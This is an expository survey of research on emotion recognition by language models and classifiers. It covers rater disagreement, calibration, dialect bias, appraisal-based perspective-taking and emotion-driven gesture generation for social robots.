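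Öhman and colleagues separated some of the sources of disagreement among readers. Their readers could label each of 1,677 passages from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* with up to three of eight emotions. The two readers who labelled most of the book put the same emotion first for 42% of the passages, but shared at least one emotion for 62%. Much of their apparent disagreement came from overlapping emotions. When one chose anger, the other was 2.4 times as likely as usual to choose disgust.

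Raters also have different labelling habits. In the GoEmotions data, some regularly ticked more labels than others who read the same comments. Even after the researchers allowed for this, raters differed over particular pairs of labels. One might routinely tick both anger and annoyance, while another might pick only one, even if neither noticed anything in the comment that the other missed.

A missing answer can look like disagreement too. A third reader of the Hemingway novel labelled only 184 passages. This reader's agreement with one of the others, measured by macro F1, was 0.08 over the whole book but 0.39 on those 184 passages. Part of the rise may have come from easier passages, since the other two readers also agreed more on them, but a blank is not the same as a judgement that no emotion is present.

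Öhman and colleagues used the English ratings in BRIGHTER to measure disagreement about whether an emotion was present separately from disagreement about its strength. Disagreement about presence varied widely between emotions and was about twice as high for fear and anxiety as for anger. Among raters who did see the emotion, disagreement about its strength varied much less. These figures do not prove that anger is easier to recognise, because raters also disagree less about the presence of a rare emotion, which they agree is usually absent.

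Designers can use these distinctions to decide which disagreements to worry about. The bakery's chatbot can apologise whether the customer is angry or annoyed. But when readers cannot decide between anger and fear, the pharmacy's assistant may need to ask a question before it replies.

Rating emotion on scales does not avoid the problem. In *Beyond Text*, Hu and Choi (2026) compared models' ratings of acted conversations with those of observers. The models received the words, the earlier turns and a written description of the speaker's volume, pitch and pace. GPT-5-mini, without examples in its prompt, reached a CCC of 0.66 for valence but only 0.39 for arousal and 0.30 for dominance. A fine-tuned Llama model scored higher, at 0.78, 0.47 and 0.44. The observers themselves had agreed far more about valence than about dominance, which is the scale that helps most to tell anger from fear.

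### Does the model know when it is unsure?

Since readers disagree, a good estimate of perceived emotion should reflect the share of readers who perceive each one. If three of five readers see annoyance in a message, one sees amusement and one sees no particular emotion, the ideal output is 60% annoyance, 20% amusement and 20% neutral. Inoshita and colleagues measured how far models fall short of this, using 640,000 responses to GoEmotions comments and EmoBank sentences.

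For GoEmotions, they calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the readers' distribution and the model's. Call the readers' distribution *p* and the model's *q*, and let *m* be the average of the two, so that *m*ₖ = (*p*ₖ + *q*ₖ)/2 for each label *k*. Then

JSD = ½ Σ *p*ₖ log₂(*p*ₖ/*m*ₖ) + ½ Σ *q*ₖ log₂(*q*ₖ/*m*ₖ)

Each sum measures how far one distribution is from the average, and a label with zero probability in that distribution adds nothing to the sum. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no label in common.

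Suppose the readers split 60/20/20 across three labels and the model puts all its probability on the first. The average of the two distributions is 80/10/10. The readers' sum is 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.8) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.1) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.1), or about 0.151. The model's sum is log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.322. Averaging the two sums gives a divergence of about 0.24. The divergence is above zero, even though the model picked the most popular label, because the model gave no probability to the labels the other 40% of readers chose. If it had put all its probability on a label that only 20% of readers chose, the divergence would be about 0.61.

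The four language models that Inoshita and colleagues tested had average divergences between 0.45 and 0.59, while a RoBERTa classifier, a small model fine-tuned on GoEmotions, had 0.30. The classifier had the advantage of learning from the same pool of raters, but a company gains the same advantage when it fine-tunes a classifier on its own labelled messages. The language models were small, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so larger models might do better.

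Even a perfect model would score above 0, because most comments had only three to five raters, and three people cannot split 60/20/20. If the wider public would split that way but the three raters split two to one, a model that described the public exactly would still have a divergence of 0.11.

Small panels do not explain the whole gap. On comments where every rater chose the same emotion, the fine-tuned classifier's average divergence fell to 0.10, while the language models' was still between 0.31 and 0.56. Three of the four language models predicted disapproval too often, by 16 to 27 percentage points, and neutral too rarely. Qwen3-8B, which had the lowest divergence of the four, favoured neutral instead. Inoshita and colleagues attribute its good score to cautious predictions rather than a better match to human judgement.

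The models' uncertainty also predicted the readers' uncertainty poorly. Across the comments, the correlation between the spread of the readers' distribution and the spread of the model's was between 0.20 and 0.24 for the language models and 0.47 for the fine-tuned classifier. So if a language model gives the same label 40 times out of 40, a designer cannot safely assume that people would agree about the message.

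The language models matched the raters best on emotions that people tend to name outright. For gratitude, the correlation between how often a model chose the label and how often the raters did was at least 0.63 for every model, but for nervousness it was at most 0.13. This is worrying for a service whose customers may be anxious without saying so.

### Correcting the probabilities

A system is well *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the messages it labels "anger, 0.7", about 70% should be angry by the standard the designer has chosen. Inoshita and colleagues had a related aim and tried three ways to bring the models' distributions closer to the raters'. Each method corrects a model's output after it has answered, and each requires some messages with human labels.

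*Temperature scaling* adjusts all the probabilities with a single number. A value above 1 flattens them, which helps if the model is generally overconfident. This adjustment happens after the model has answered, unlike the temperature setting that controls how the model picks words. *Bias correction* adjusts each emotion separately. If a model names disapproval 27 percentage points too often, the method subtracts 0.27 from its probability for disapproval and rescales the rest to add up to 1. *Isotonic regression* is more flexible. For each emotion, it uses the labelled messages to learn what share of human labels usually corresponds to each model probability. It might convert 0.7 for annoyance to 0.4 and 0.3 to 0.25, but it can never reverse their order.

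The table gives the average divergence from the raters before and after each correction. Lower is better.

| Model | No correction | Temperature scaling | Bias correction | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.546 | 0.505 | 0.491 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.562 | 0.559 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.572 | 0.518 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.449 | 0.487 | 0.471 |

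Isotonic regression worked best for three of the models, cutting their divergence by 12% to 14%. Both it and bias correction made Qwen3-8B worse, probably because that model had little consistent bias to remove, so a designer should test a correction on fresh messages before using it. None of the corrected models came close to the fine-tuned classifier's divergence of 0.30. A correction can change the overall level of annoyance in a model's estimates without adding the context needed to distinguish one annoyed message from another.

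All of these methods calibrate a model to readers' judgments. The designer would need labels from customers themselves for the pharmacy's 0.7 to mean a 70% chance that the customer would call herself angry. The pharmacy could collect some by occasionally asking customers how they felt, but those who answer may not be typical.

### Errors that fall unevenly

An average also hides whose emotions a model misreads most often. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested models on African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English with its own consistent grammar, in which "I be out every Friday" describes a habit. The study used 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of them with many features of AAVE. The reference labels for that half came only from African American speakers of AAVE, while a mixed group labelled the rest.

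Among tweets that were not angry by this standard, SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, labeled 25% of those with few or no AAVE features as angry, and 60% of those with many. GPT-4o-mini made this mistake less often, but its rate was 2.8 times as high for AAVE. It also missed joy four times as often in AAVE. Such a system would be more likely to treat a cheerful customer as hostile if she wrote in AAVE.

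Swearing accounts for some of this. Some features of AAVE involve words that outsiders take as profanity or insults but speakers may use for emphasis or in fun. These features had more influence on the labels given by the models and by annotators who did not speak AAVE than on those given by AAVE speakers. The models' labels also generally matched those of the non-speakers more closely than those of the speakers.

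For anger, the difference seems unlikely to come from using different people to label the two halves. The AAVE speakers saw more anger than the other annotators did, so relying on them should have reduced false alarms. But the panel included only three AAVE speakers, and about a quarter of the tweets rich in AAVE had a single annotator. Dorn and colleagues also counted an emotion as present if SpanEmo gave it a score as low as 0.05, which probably raised its false alarms in both halves. They compared SpanEmo with readers' labels, so what the people who wrote the tweets felt is unknown.

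The researchers also tested Latimer, a model built on GPT and fine-tuned on oral histories, folk tales and community publications. Its rate of falsely detecting anger was still 2.6 times as high for AAVE, and it missed joy 3.5 times as often. More varied training data may help, but it helped only a little here.

Background also affects human readers. In the study by Li and colleagues, readers who shared the author's age group, gender and race matched the author's labels better than other readers did. The groups were too small to show whether gender, age or race made the difference. Telling the language models these details about the author produced a statistically significant change but hardly any practical improvement. That is a weak reason to collect sensitive information, and giving it to a model encourages the model to rely on stereotypes.

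Accuracy may also vary with language and culture. A classifier trained on GoEmotions learns how the dataset's raters in India perceived Reddit comments, and readers elsewhere might perceive some of them differently. Inoshita and colleagues tested only English, so their results don't show how often a pharmacy's assistant would misread customers who write in Spanish or Hausa. The pharmacy would have to test each language separately, using labels from people who speak it, preferably the customers themselves.

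## Does an emotion estimate give the agent the other person's perspective?

*Perspective-taking* means working out how a situation looks and feels to another person, including what they wanted, what they believe has happened and what they expect next. Even if the pharmacy's software correctly labels a customer's message "anger", the label contains none of this information.

The argument that an emotion estimate reveals a person's perspective is based on appraisal, the idea that people's emotions follow from how they judge events. If they do, an emotion is evidence of those judgements and of the goals behind them. *Emotionally Aligned* (Hota, Zhang and Jokinen, 2026) describes one sports fan who is happy because his team won a championship and another who is sad because his team lost it. Anyone who knows the result can tell from a fan's mood which team he supports.

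*Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Amy, who applies to a local state college and a private one and ends up disappointed. A friend who knows she preferred the state college can infer that it rejected her. A friend who knows which college rejected her can infer which one she preferred. Both friends combine her disappointment with another fact. Someone who knows only that she is disappointed can infer little more than that she didn't get something she wanted.

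The researchers built test questions from such stories, each of which had an outcome, two appraisals and an emotion. They gave three of these in each question and asked for the fourth. When the missing item was the character's goal, GPT-4, reasoning step by step, chose the most popular human answer 89% of the time, compared with 86% for individual people and 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse than people at inferring whether the character thought the outcome was safe (61% against 70%).

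So models can infer goals from emotions when they have enough other information. But these stories left out only one fact at a time, and Amy is fictional. Models were scored on whether they agreed with most participants, not on whether they correctly inferred what a real applicant wanted.

### Why the step backwards is weak

A message to a pharmacy usually leaves out much more. Three customers might each write, "This is unbelievable. Sort it out." The first customer's pills are late. The pharmacy has charged the second customer twice. A courier left the third customer's parcel with a neighbour, who now knows what medicine she takes. All three are angry and blame the pharmacy, but a refund would help only the second.

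Bayes' rule shows how much the anger reveals. For a possible cause *C* and an emotion *E*,

P(*C* | *E*) = P(*E* | *C*) × P(*C*) / P(*E*)

An emotion points to a cause only if that cause produces it more often than the other causes do. Suppose late pills account for 60% of such complaints, double charges for 30% and breaches of privacy for 10%, and each makes 80% of customers angry. Learning that a customer is angry then leaves the chances at 60%, 30% and 10%. Fear, which the software missed in the original example, would be more informative. If it affects 40% of customers with late pills, 5% of those charged twice and 20% of those whose privacy was breached, there is an 87% chance that a frightened customer is waiting for pills.

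Real anger gives some information about how a person sees a situation. In *The Appraisal Basis of Anger*, Kuppens, Van Mechelen and colleagues (2003) asked people to describe recent unpleasant situations and the emotions they had felt. Two appraisals were specific to anger: that someone else was responsible, and that this person had behaved with arrogant entitlement. An agent that detects anger can therefore reasonably guess that the customer blames somebody, but it can't tell whom she blames or for what. This guess may be wrong, because people can still feel anger when one of its usual appraisals is missing, though less often and less strongly.

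Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, directly tested whether models can reason backwards from an emotion to its cause. In their stories, two people could each cooperate with the other or betray them. The researchers gave three small open models and OpenAI's o3-mini one character's emotion and asked what had happened and how the character saw it. The models tended to give the same outcome for anger, disappointment and regret: the character had cooperated and the other person had not. They also had trouble connecting particular emotions with who was to blame, though newer models may well do better at that. Giving the same outcome for all three emotions is less clearly a mistake, since a betrayal can leave someone angry, disappointed and sorry to have trusted the other person.

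*Unveiling the Cognitive Compass* (2026) describes a procedure that explicitly includes perspective-taking. The model infers the appraisals behind a speaker's emotion, keeps them separate from other people's feelings, and then picks the one earlier utterance that best explains them. It must pick the most plausible utterance even when the evidence is weak. This rule makes sense for labelling a dialogue, but it would be risky in a pharmacy. The woman took her last pill this morning and never mentioned it, so no earlier utterance contains the real cause.

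### The view of an average observer

*GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* (Tak and Gratch, 2024) is an early study of whose assumptions a model uses if it fills such gaps. It used 1,200 short descriptions of events that people had experienced. Each writer had rated the event on 21 appraisals and chosen an emotion, and five readers had then tried to judge the writer's appraisals and emotion from the text. GPT-4 did the same task.

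GPT-4's emotion labels agreed more with the readers' majority choice than with the authors' own labels. Its appraisals were closer to the readers' average on 20 of the 21 scales. The table shows agreement on six of these scales, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Appraisal | GPT-4 and average reader | GPT-4 and author | Average reader and author |
|---|---|---|---|
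| The event was pleasant | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Someone else was responsible | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| The event mattered to the author's goals | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| The event was urgent | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| The author could foresee the consequences | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| The author could accept the consequences | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Part of the gap between the first two columns is statistical. Averaging five readers' ratings cancels out some of their individual quirks, while each author gave only one rating, so almost any sensible judge would agree more with the readers' average than with the author. The last two columns are a fairer comparison, where GPT-4 did about as well as the readers on several appraisals and worse on others.

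An outsider can tell that an event was unpleasant and often who caused it. The items in the bottom rows depend more on the person's circumstances and character. Accepting what has happened is a form of coping, but neither GPT-4 nor the readers could judge from the text whether someone could do so. The readers also barely agreed with one another about it.

An average rating can also misrepresent every reader's view. If two readers rate the urgency of a late delivery 5 and three rate it 1, the mean is 2.6, which is far from both ratings. The urgency also depends on the customer. A late parcel is a nuisance to someone with a month's supply of the product at home but an emergency to someone with none, and a model that assumes the typical case will misjudge how urgent the delay is for the second customer.

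Tak and Gratch argue that the observer's view is still useful because it is more standardised than self-reports, raises fewer privacy concerns, and suits applications that have no information about the individual. For example, they think a storytelling program should follow general social perceptions, while a model for personal therapy must follow what its user actually feels. They also warn that relying on an average could over-generalise and reinforce social biases. A pharmacy's assistant is closer to the therapy case when a customer's health depends on the reply.

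### Testing the reasoning behind an emotion

A model can pick the right emotion without working out why the person feels it. To separate the two, *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) collected people's interpretations of events along with their emotions. A thousand people in Britain and the United States each described a recent emotional event. They explained in their own words how much it had mattered, whether it had gone as expected, how it had helped or hurt them, whether they had felt in control, and who was responsible. They then rated 22 specific appraisals of the event and reported all the emotions that applied. For 500 of the stories, five observers read only the story and answered the same questions as if they were its author.

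Of six models given the same test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 predicted the authors' appraisal ratings slightly better than the observers did, and were also better at identifying negative emotions. The observers did better on positive emotions on the main measure, and the models often missed hope and gratitude. The models were weakest on responsibility, control and certainty, which is a serious weakness for the pharmacy because these appraisals help to tell anger from fear.

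The researchers then added explanations to the stories and asked the models to predict the ratings again. Some explanations came from the story's author and others from the model. The table shows the error in the predicted appraisals, where 0 would be perfect. The observers' error was 0.389.

| Model | Story only | With the author's explanation | With the model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.357 | 0.338 | 0.374 |
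| GPT-5.2 | 0.365 | 0.343 | 0.376 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.430 | 0.394 | 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.395 | 0.343 | 0.362 |
| PsyLLM | 0.349 | 0.347 | 0.371 |
| EmoLLaMA | 0.443 | 0.434 | 0.444 |

The author's explanation helped every model, though sometimes only a little, while the model's own explanation helped only Llama. Using their own explanations also made all six models worse at identifying negative emotions, and Sun and colleagues noticed that these explanations tended to use exaggerated emotional language. The author's explanation adds new facts, whereas the model can only rework the story, and any detail it invents then looks like evidence.

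This seems to conflict with Gandhi and colleagues' finding that step-by-step reasoning raised models' agreement with people by about 7 percentage points. The results probably differ because the stories in that study stated the facts that the answer depended on, so working through them helped, whereas real accounts leave such facts out.

*CAREBench* also tested whether the models used the explanations. In stories that the author and an observer had rated in opposing ways, the researchers replaced the author's explanation with the observer's. Claude, GPT and Qwen usually changed their predicted ratings in the right direction. EmoLLaMA, a model trained specifically on emotion tasks, hardly responded to the change. Llama and PsyLLM responded weakly, even though both were reasonably good at naming negative emotions from the story alone. A correct label is therefore poor evidence that a model has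 followed the person's reasoning.

The four smaller models were also bad at predicting which appraisals observers would disagree about. Giving them an observer's age, background and personality scores did not reliably help, but giving them the observer's reasoning helped modestly.

An ordinary chatbot would probably do worse than these results suggest. A chatbot had helped people write the stories by asking what happened, what they had wanted and how they felt. Few people volunteer all of this information when they complain about a parcel, for example.

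People's inner reasons are hard to recover from video too. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes*, tested models on 646 clips, most of them with frames and subtitles but no sound. Every model was better at identifying the outside event that caused an emotion than the belief or concern that made the event matter to the person. In one clip, a shop employee stays friendly while a customer announces that he is going to steal some shoes. The exchange looks pleasant, but the employee is anxious. The three models examined most closely also inferred that people were disguising their feelings in 76% to 96% of the cases where they were not.

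### Imagining a view or asking for it

People also overrate their ability to imagine what others think. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) described several tests of social understanding to 336 people, and about two-thirds expected that taking the other person's perspective would improve accuracy. The researchers then ran 25 experiments in which participants judged emotions from faces and postures, told real smiles from fake ones, spotted lies, and predicted the preferences of strangers and partners. Overall, instructions to take the other person's perspective made them slightly less accurate (*d* = −0.23). The instructions tended to make people rely less on their own point of view, but what they used instead was no more accurate.

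The last experiment compared imagining with asking. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted how strongly the other would agree with 20 opinion statements, on a seven-point scale. Some just guessed. Others first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. The rest spent the five minutes asking their partner about half or all of the statements. On average, the guessers got 4.9 answers exactly right, the imaginers 4.0, and those who asked about every statement 8.6. The difference between guessers and imaginers could be due to chance, although the imaginers were clearly worse on another measure.

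The participants hardly noticed the difference. The guessers thought they had about 12.6 answers right and those who asked about everything thought they had 14.8, so both groups were far too confident. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a review of research on judging other minds, likewise found that people seem largely unable to tell when they are using an effective method. It recommends getting the other person's view directly, which it considers the most widely effective method.

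An agent can also ask, which takes an extra turn, but the experiment showed a benefit only for the statements the couples had discussed. Asking about half of the statements did not improve predictions for the other half. The agent therefore has to ask about the fact it needs. If it asks "Are you upset about the delay?", it may learn that the woman is upset but not that she has run out of pills.

The couples also reported opinions, which may be easier to put into words than feelings, and they were talking to a partner rather than a company. The participants were human, so the experiment alone doesn't prove that imagining fails for language models. *CAREBench* provides better evidence about language models, and most of the models it tested showed a similar pattern.

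### Understanding, sharing and caring

Imagining another person's view can increase empathy, make people feel closer to one another and encourage cooperation in negotiations, and Eyal and colleagues don't conclude that it is useless. These benefits don't require the imagined view to be accurate, so it helps to distinguish perspective-taking from two things that often accompany it.

Understanding another person's perspective differs from sharing their emotion, such as feeling sad because they are sad, and from caring about them, which means wanting things to go well for them. A pharmacist may understand that a customer is frightened and care enough to find her some pills without feeling frightened himself. A fraudster may understand her fear just as well and see a chance to exploit it. A friend may start to feel her fear over the telephone before hearing what caused it.

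An emotion estimate is none of these. At best it is a starting point for perspective-taking.

### Is the emotion enough to respond well?

Even so, an agent may rarely need the person's perspective. A reply that briefly acknowledges the problem, avoids jokes and moves quickly to solving it suits any angry customer. Gandhi and colleagues cite research in which people found AI-written replies more empathic than those of trained crisis responders. This supports the view, but in at least one of the studies they cite, the judges were third parties, who may not notice when a reply misses what the person needed.

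Li, Zhang and colleagues disagree and argue that an empathetic agent needs to know where an emotion comes from to respond appropriately. Hota and colleagues would provide this knowledge by giving language models an explicit model of how the user appraises events. Their own tests suggest this is needed. GPT-4o's ratings of how strong anxiety, despair, irritation and rage were tracked people's ratings fairly well (*R*² = 0.61), but when it had to choose one of the four for each story, its choices were unrelated to people's (*R*² = 0.00). The evidence is thin because there were only four stories, but the distinction matters because these emotions call for different help.

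The estimate can reasonably guide the manner of a reply, but it is a poor guide to the content, which depends on the cause of the emotion. A wrong guess about the cause can be worse than no guess. If the avatar assumes that the woman is angry about a double charge and warmly offers her a refund, its tone may be perfect, but the offer doesn't help her get her pills.

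## How is an inferred emotion turned into gesture?

An agent with a body can use an emotion estimate to decide how to move. The pharmacy's avatar uses a *reactive display*, answering inferred anger with calm concern. A robot from Tufts University in Massachusetts uses *mirroring*, showing the emotion its software has inferred in the person. This display is meant for other people in the room.

In *Emotion Expression in a Socially Assistive Robot for Persons with Parkinson's Disease*, Valenti, Block and colleagues (2020) inferred emotion from a speaker's words and had Nao, a small humanoid robot, act it out beside the speaker. The robot is intended for people with Parkinson's disease, which can stiffen the face into a mask, so that a person may look angry or apathetic while describing a happy day. The paper cites research in which even specialists found it hard to set aside this false impression.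 The disease can also flatten the voice and reduce gestures, but the words still carry emotion. The researchers hope the robot will help caregivers understand the person, though displaying somebody else's feelings raises ethical problems.

### From a sentence to a number

Speech recognition software transcribes the person's speech. A detector then sorts each utterance into one of five classes of valence, from 0 (strongly negative) through 2 (neutral) to 4 (strongly positive).

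Valenti and colleagues trained the detector on interviews in which 106 people with Parkinson's described a frustrating and an enjoyable experience from the past week. More than 1,000 members of the public read the transcripts and rated 7,713 sentences for valence and arousal. The raters agreed too little about arousal for those ratings to be useful, so the researchers kept only valence. They chose outsiders who saw only the text so that the reduced facial expression Parkinson's can cause would not mislead them. This was sensible, but the labels still record the emotion that readers perceived, which may differ from what the speakers felt.

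The detector works in two stages. The first uses latent Dirichlet allocation, which finds groups of words, called topics, that tend to occur in the same texts. One topic might contain "doctor", "appointment" and "waiting". The researchers set the number of topics at 100, and the program estimates how much of each topic is present in each new utterance. In the second stage, a small neural network with two layers of 50 units converts these 100 estimates into one of the five classes.

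This method ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "the nurse was kind, not rude" from "the nurse was rude, not kind". A current language model would probably do better, and the rest of the system could stay the same because it takes only a number from 0 to 4 as input. Valenti and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the five-class detector, so readers can't tell how often the robot would display the wrong emotion.

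### Smoothing out a misreading

A single misreading could make the robot slump in the middle of a happy story. To soften such errors, the program blends each new class with the earlier ones:

*e*(new) = 0.6 × *c* + 0.4 × *e*(old)

Here *c* is the latest class and *e* is the smoothed value, which starts equal to the first class. The program then converts *e* from the 0–4 scale to an emotional "force" between −100 and +100, *F* = 50 × (*e* − 2).

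Suppose a man describes his granddaughter's wedding in four cheerful sentences. In the third, he says he cried all through the speeches, and the detector labels that sentence as misery.

| Sentence | Class | Smoothed value | Force | Force without smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | +50 | +50 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | +50 | +50 |
| 3 (misread) | 0 | 1.2 | −40 | −100 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.28 | +14 | +50 |

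Smoothing reduces the error but does not remove it. The force still turns negative at the third sentence, and it is too weak at the fourth, even though the detector was right about that sentence.

The rule also delays real changes. If the man's mood really had collapsed and every later sentence were in class 0, the force would go to −40, then −76, then −90. The program cannot distinguish a mistake from a sudden change of mood. A weight of 0.3 on the latest class, instead of 0.6, would have kept the force at +5 after the misreading, but three truly miserable sentences in a row would have lowered it only to −49. The researchers chose 0.6 without testing alternatives and suggest future work could look for the best value.

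Averaging helps only with scattered errors. If the detector consistently mistakes a speaker's dry humour for misery, the smoothed value will be wrong too.

### A spring that returns to neutral

The force does not select a gesture directly. It pushes an imaginary particle along a line that runs from negative to positive valence, and a spring pulls the particle back towards neutral. The particle moves according to this equation:

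*x*″ = (−*kx* − *bx*′) / *m* + *F*

- *x* is the particle's position, with 0 as neutral. *x*′ is its velocity and *x*″ its acceleration.
- *k* is the stiffness of the spring. The term −*kx* pulls the particle back, and pulls harder the further it has gone, so an extreme display takes a stronger force than a mild one.
- *b* is the damping. The term −*bx*′ resists movement in either direction, like thick oil.
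- *m* is the particle's mass, which the researchers set to 1.
- *F* is the emotional force from the smoothing step.

Without damping, the particle would swing back and forth forever, and one cheerful remark would leave the robot alternating between happiness and sadness. The researchers use critical damping, the smallest amount that prevents this oscillation, by setting *b* to 2√(*km*).

Each new estimate sets the force for six seconds. If no other estimate arrives in that time, the force drops to zero and the spring returns the particle to neutral. The idea comes from a theory that an emotion outlasts the event that triggered it and then slowly fades.

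The paper does not give the value of *k*. If *k* were 1, for example, a force of +50 would move the particle to about 13 after one second, 30 after two and 49 after six. Two seconds after the force stopped, the particle would have fallen back to about 20.

The line has seven zones, each with a gesture that the robot repeats for as long as the particle stays there. To get from dejection to delight, the particle has to cross the zones in between, so the robot makes milder gestures on the way.

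### The seven gestures

Three of the gestures are positive, three are negative and one is neutral. In the positive ones, Nao raises its arms and head and moves quickly and directly. In the negative ones, it lets its chest droop, lowers its head and brings its hands towards its face, all more slowly. These cues come from earlier studies of human and robot movement.

Twenty-five people watched a ten-second video of each gesture, in random order and mixed with four unrelated gestures. They rated the positive gestures as clearly more positive than the negative ones, but were less good at telling the three positive gestures apart, or the three negative ones. Viewers may therefore see the seven steps as little more than "good", "neutral" and "bad".

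Another weakness of the design is that it ties speed to valence, so the robot has no gesture for emotions that are both unpleasant and agitated. Every negative emotion produces slow movement. That suits sadness, but the robot would also droop in response to a user's anger, and its gesture for fear would look much the same.

### What did viewers make of it?

Valenti and colleagues tested the whole system online with 161 people, who each watched one video. In it, an actor with a masked face and a flat voice spoke the words of a real interview with a person with Parkinson's, while the Nao robot gestured beside him. The interview was not part of the training data. Viewers said whether the robot's behaviour was connected to the speech. They also rated how well its gestures matched the speech, on a five-point scale that appears to run from 0 to 4.

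| Experiment | Version of the robot | Saw a connection | Average match rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full system | 80.7% | 1.96 |
| 1 | Random gestures | 41% | 1.14 |
| 2: every utterance expressed | With spring | 76% | 1.92 |
| 2: every utterance expressed | Without spring | 74% | 1.74 |
| 3: every third utterance expressed | With spring | 85% | 1.96 |
| 3: every third utterance expressed | Without spring | 48% | 1.16 |

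The first experiment shows that the gestures followed the speech well enough for most people to notice. But 41% of people saw a connection when there was none, which shows how readily people find meaning in a robot's movements. Reporting only the 80.7% would have made the result look much more impressive than it should.

The spring made no significant difference when the robot expressed every utterance, but it made a large difference when the robot expressed only every third one, as might happen if the speech recogniser missed some. Without the spring, the robot did about as badly as the one that moved at random.

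Valenti and colleagues tested the spring by removing two-thirds of the emotion estimates, but they did not add wrong ones. They conclude that the spring makes the system robust to recognition errors, but the experiment supports this only for missing estimates. They had predicted that the spring would help by returning the robot to neutral, whereas a robot without it would keep repeating an old gesture. That is probably what happened. A simple timer that stopped each gesture after six seconds might have done nearly as well.

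Even the best match ratings were only about halfway up the scale, and no patients or caregivers took part. Viewers judged that the gestures fitted the speech, but they could also hear the words, so they may not have learned anything more about the speaker from the gestures.

*Effects of Robot Non-Verbal Behaviors on Human Emotion Recognition in Human–Robot Communication* comes closer to testing that. Twelve adults rated the emotions in stories they heard with and without a robot's gestures, body movements and gaze. They recognised both joy and sadness more strongly when the robot moved. The sample is tiny, and the experimenters had matched the movements to the stories in advance, so the robot never showed a wrongly inferred emotion.

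Timing is also a problem in live use. The Tufts robot's gestures lagged behind the words by up to about 1.5 seconds on average. When a speaker paused, the recogniser split the speech into shorter pieces, which reduced the delay but gave the detector less text to analyse at a time. This is a drawback in a system for people whose illness can cause long pauses.

### Fitting gestures to particular words

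Nao's gestures express a general mood and are not connected to individual words, whereas people also use gestures that relate to what they are saying. *A Review of Evaluation Practices of Gesture Generation in Embodied Conversational Agents* (Wolfert, Robinson and Belpaeme, 2021) follows a standard division of co-speech gestures into four kinds. An iconic gesture resembles the thing described, such as a slicing movement for cutting a tomato. A metaphoric gesture stands for an abstract idea, such as holding out an open palm to "present" a problem. A deictic gesture points, and a beat gesture follows the rhythm of speech.

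Early systems used handwritten rules to choose gestures. Many newer ones learn from recordings of people talking. Systems that learn from sound alone mostly produce beat gestures, because sound carries the rhythm but loses much of the meaning. Text is a better source for iconic and metaphoric gestures.

Emotion can then change how the agent performs a gesture. *Toward Automated Generation of Affective Gestures from Text* (Spitale and Matarić, 2021) describes a design in which a word's meaning determines the gesture's shape. If the word suggests a container, for example, the robot might outline a box. The word's valence and arousal determine how fast and how large the movement is. The program ranks the candidate gestures, and the robot performs one per sentence. The design is easy to inspect, but Spitale and Matarić had not yet tested it when they described it. It also takes emotion mainly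 from a word list, so a robot reading out the bakery customer's complaint might gesture happily at "party".

*Efficient Emotion-Aware Iconic Gesture Prediction for Robot Co-Speech* (Montiel-Vazquez, Arzate Cruz and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network to predict, for each word a robot is about to speak, whether to make an iconic gesture and how strong the gesture should be. The network takes as input the sentence and the emotion the robot should display, so another part of the system has to choose the emotion.

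The researchers trained the network on about 18,000 sentences from BEAT2, a collection of recorded monologues in which people have marked the strength of the iconic gestures word by word. They compared it with GPT-4o:

| Measure | New network | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of placement (average of the two classes) | 68.6% | 53.4% |
| F1 for placement (average of the two classes) | 47.8 | 52.9 |
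| Correlation with human ratings of strength | 0.20 | 0.09 |

The paper states that the network beats GPT-4o on every measure of placement, but the network's reported F1 is lower than GPT-4o's. Most words need no iconic gesture, and the network probably marks too many of them, so a robot that relied on it might gesture far more than a person would.

The network's predictions of strength are also poor, slightly worse overall than always predicting the average strength. Its advantage is speed, since it needs about a thousandth of a second per prediction and doesn't have to wait for the audio.

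Montiel-Vazquez and colleagues ran the network on Haru, a social robot. When the network marks a word, Haru plays a ready-made animation that suits the emotion and its predicted strength. The network takes only one emotion for each utterance, so it cannot properly handle a sentence that shifts from fun to sadness. The researchers did not ask people what they thought of the result.

### Choosing words and gestures together

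A language model that writes the robot's reply can also choose the gestures. The simplest method is to list the robot's movements in the prompt and ask the model to insert them into its text. *Simultaneous text and gesture generation for social robots with small language models* (Galatolo and Winkle, 2025) found that small models often misspelled gesture names or invented movements the robot could not perform. For Pepper, a humanoid robot, nearly half of the gestures from the smaller models contained an error.

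Models generally chose better gestures when asked to reason about each part of their reply. For example, if a user says she is feeling really down, the model writes a reply, splits it into segments, chooses a suitable movement for each, and translates the movements into the robot's commands. The user has to wait while the model completes these steps.

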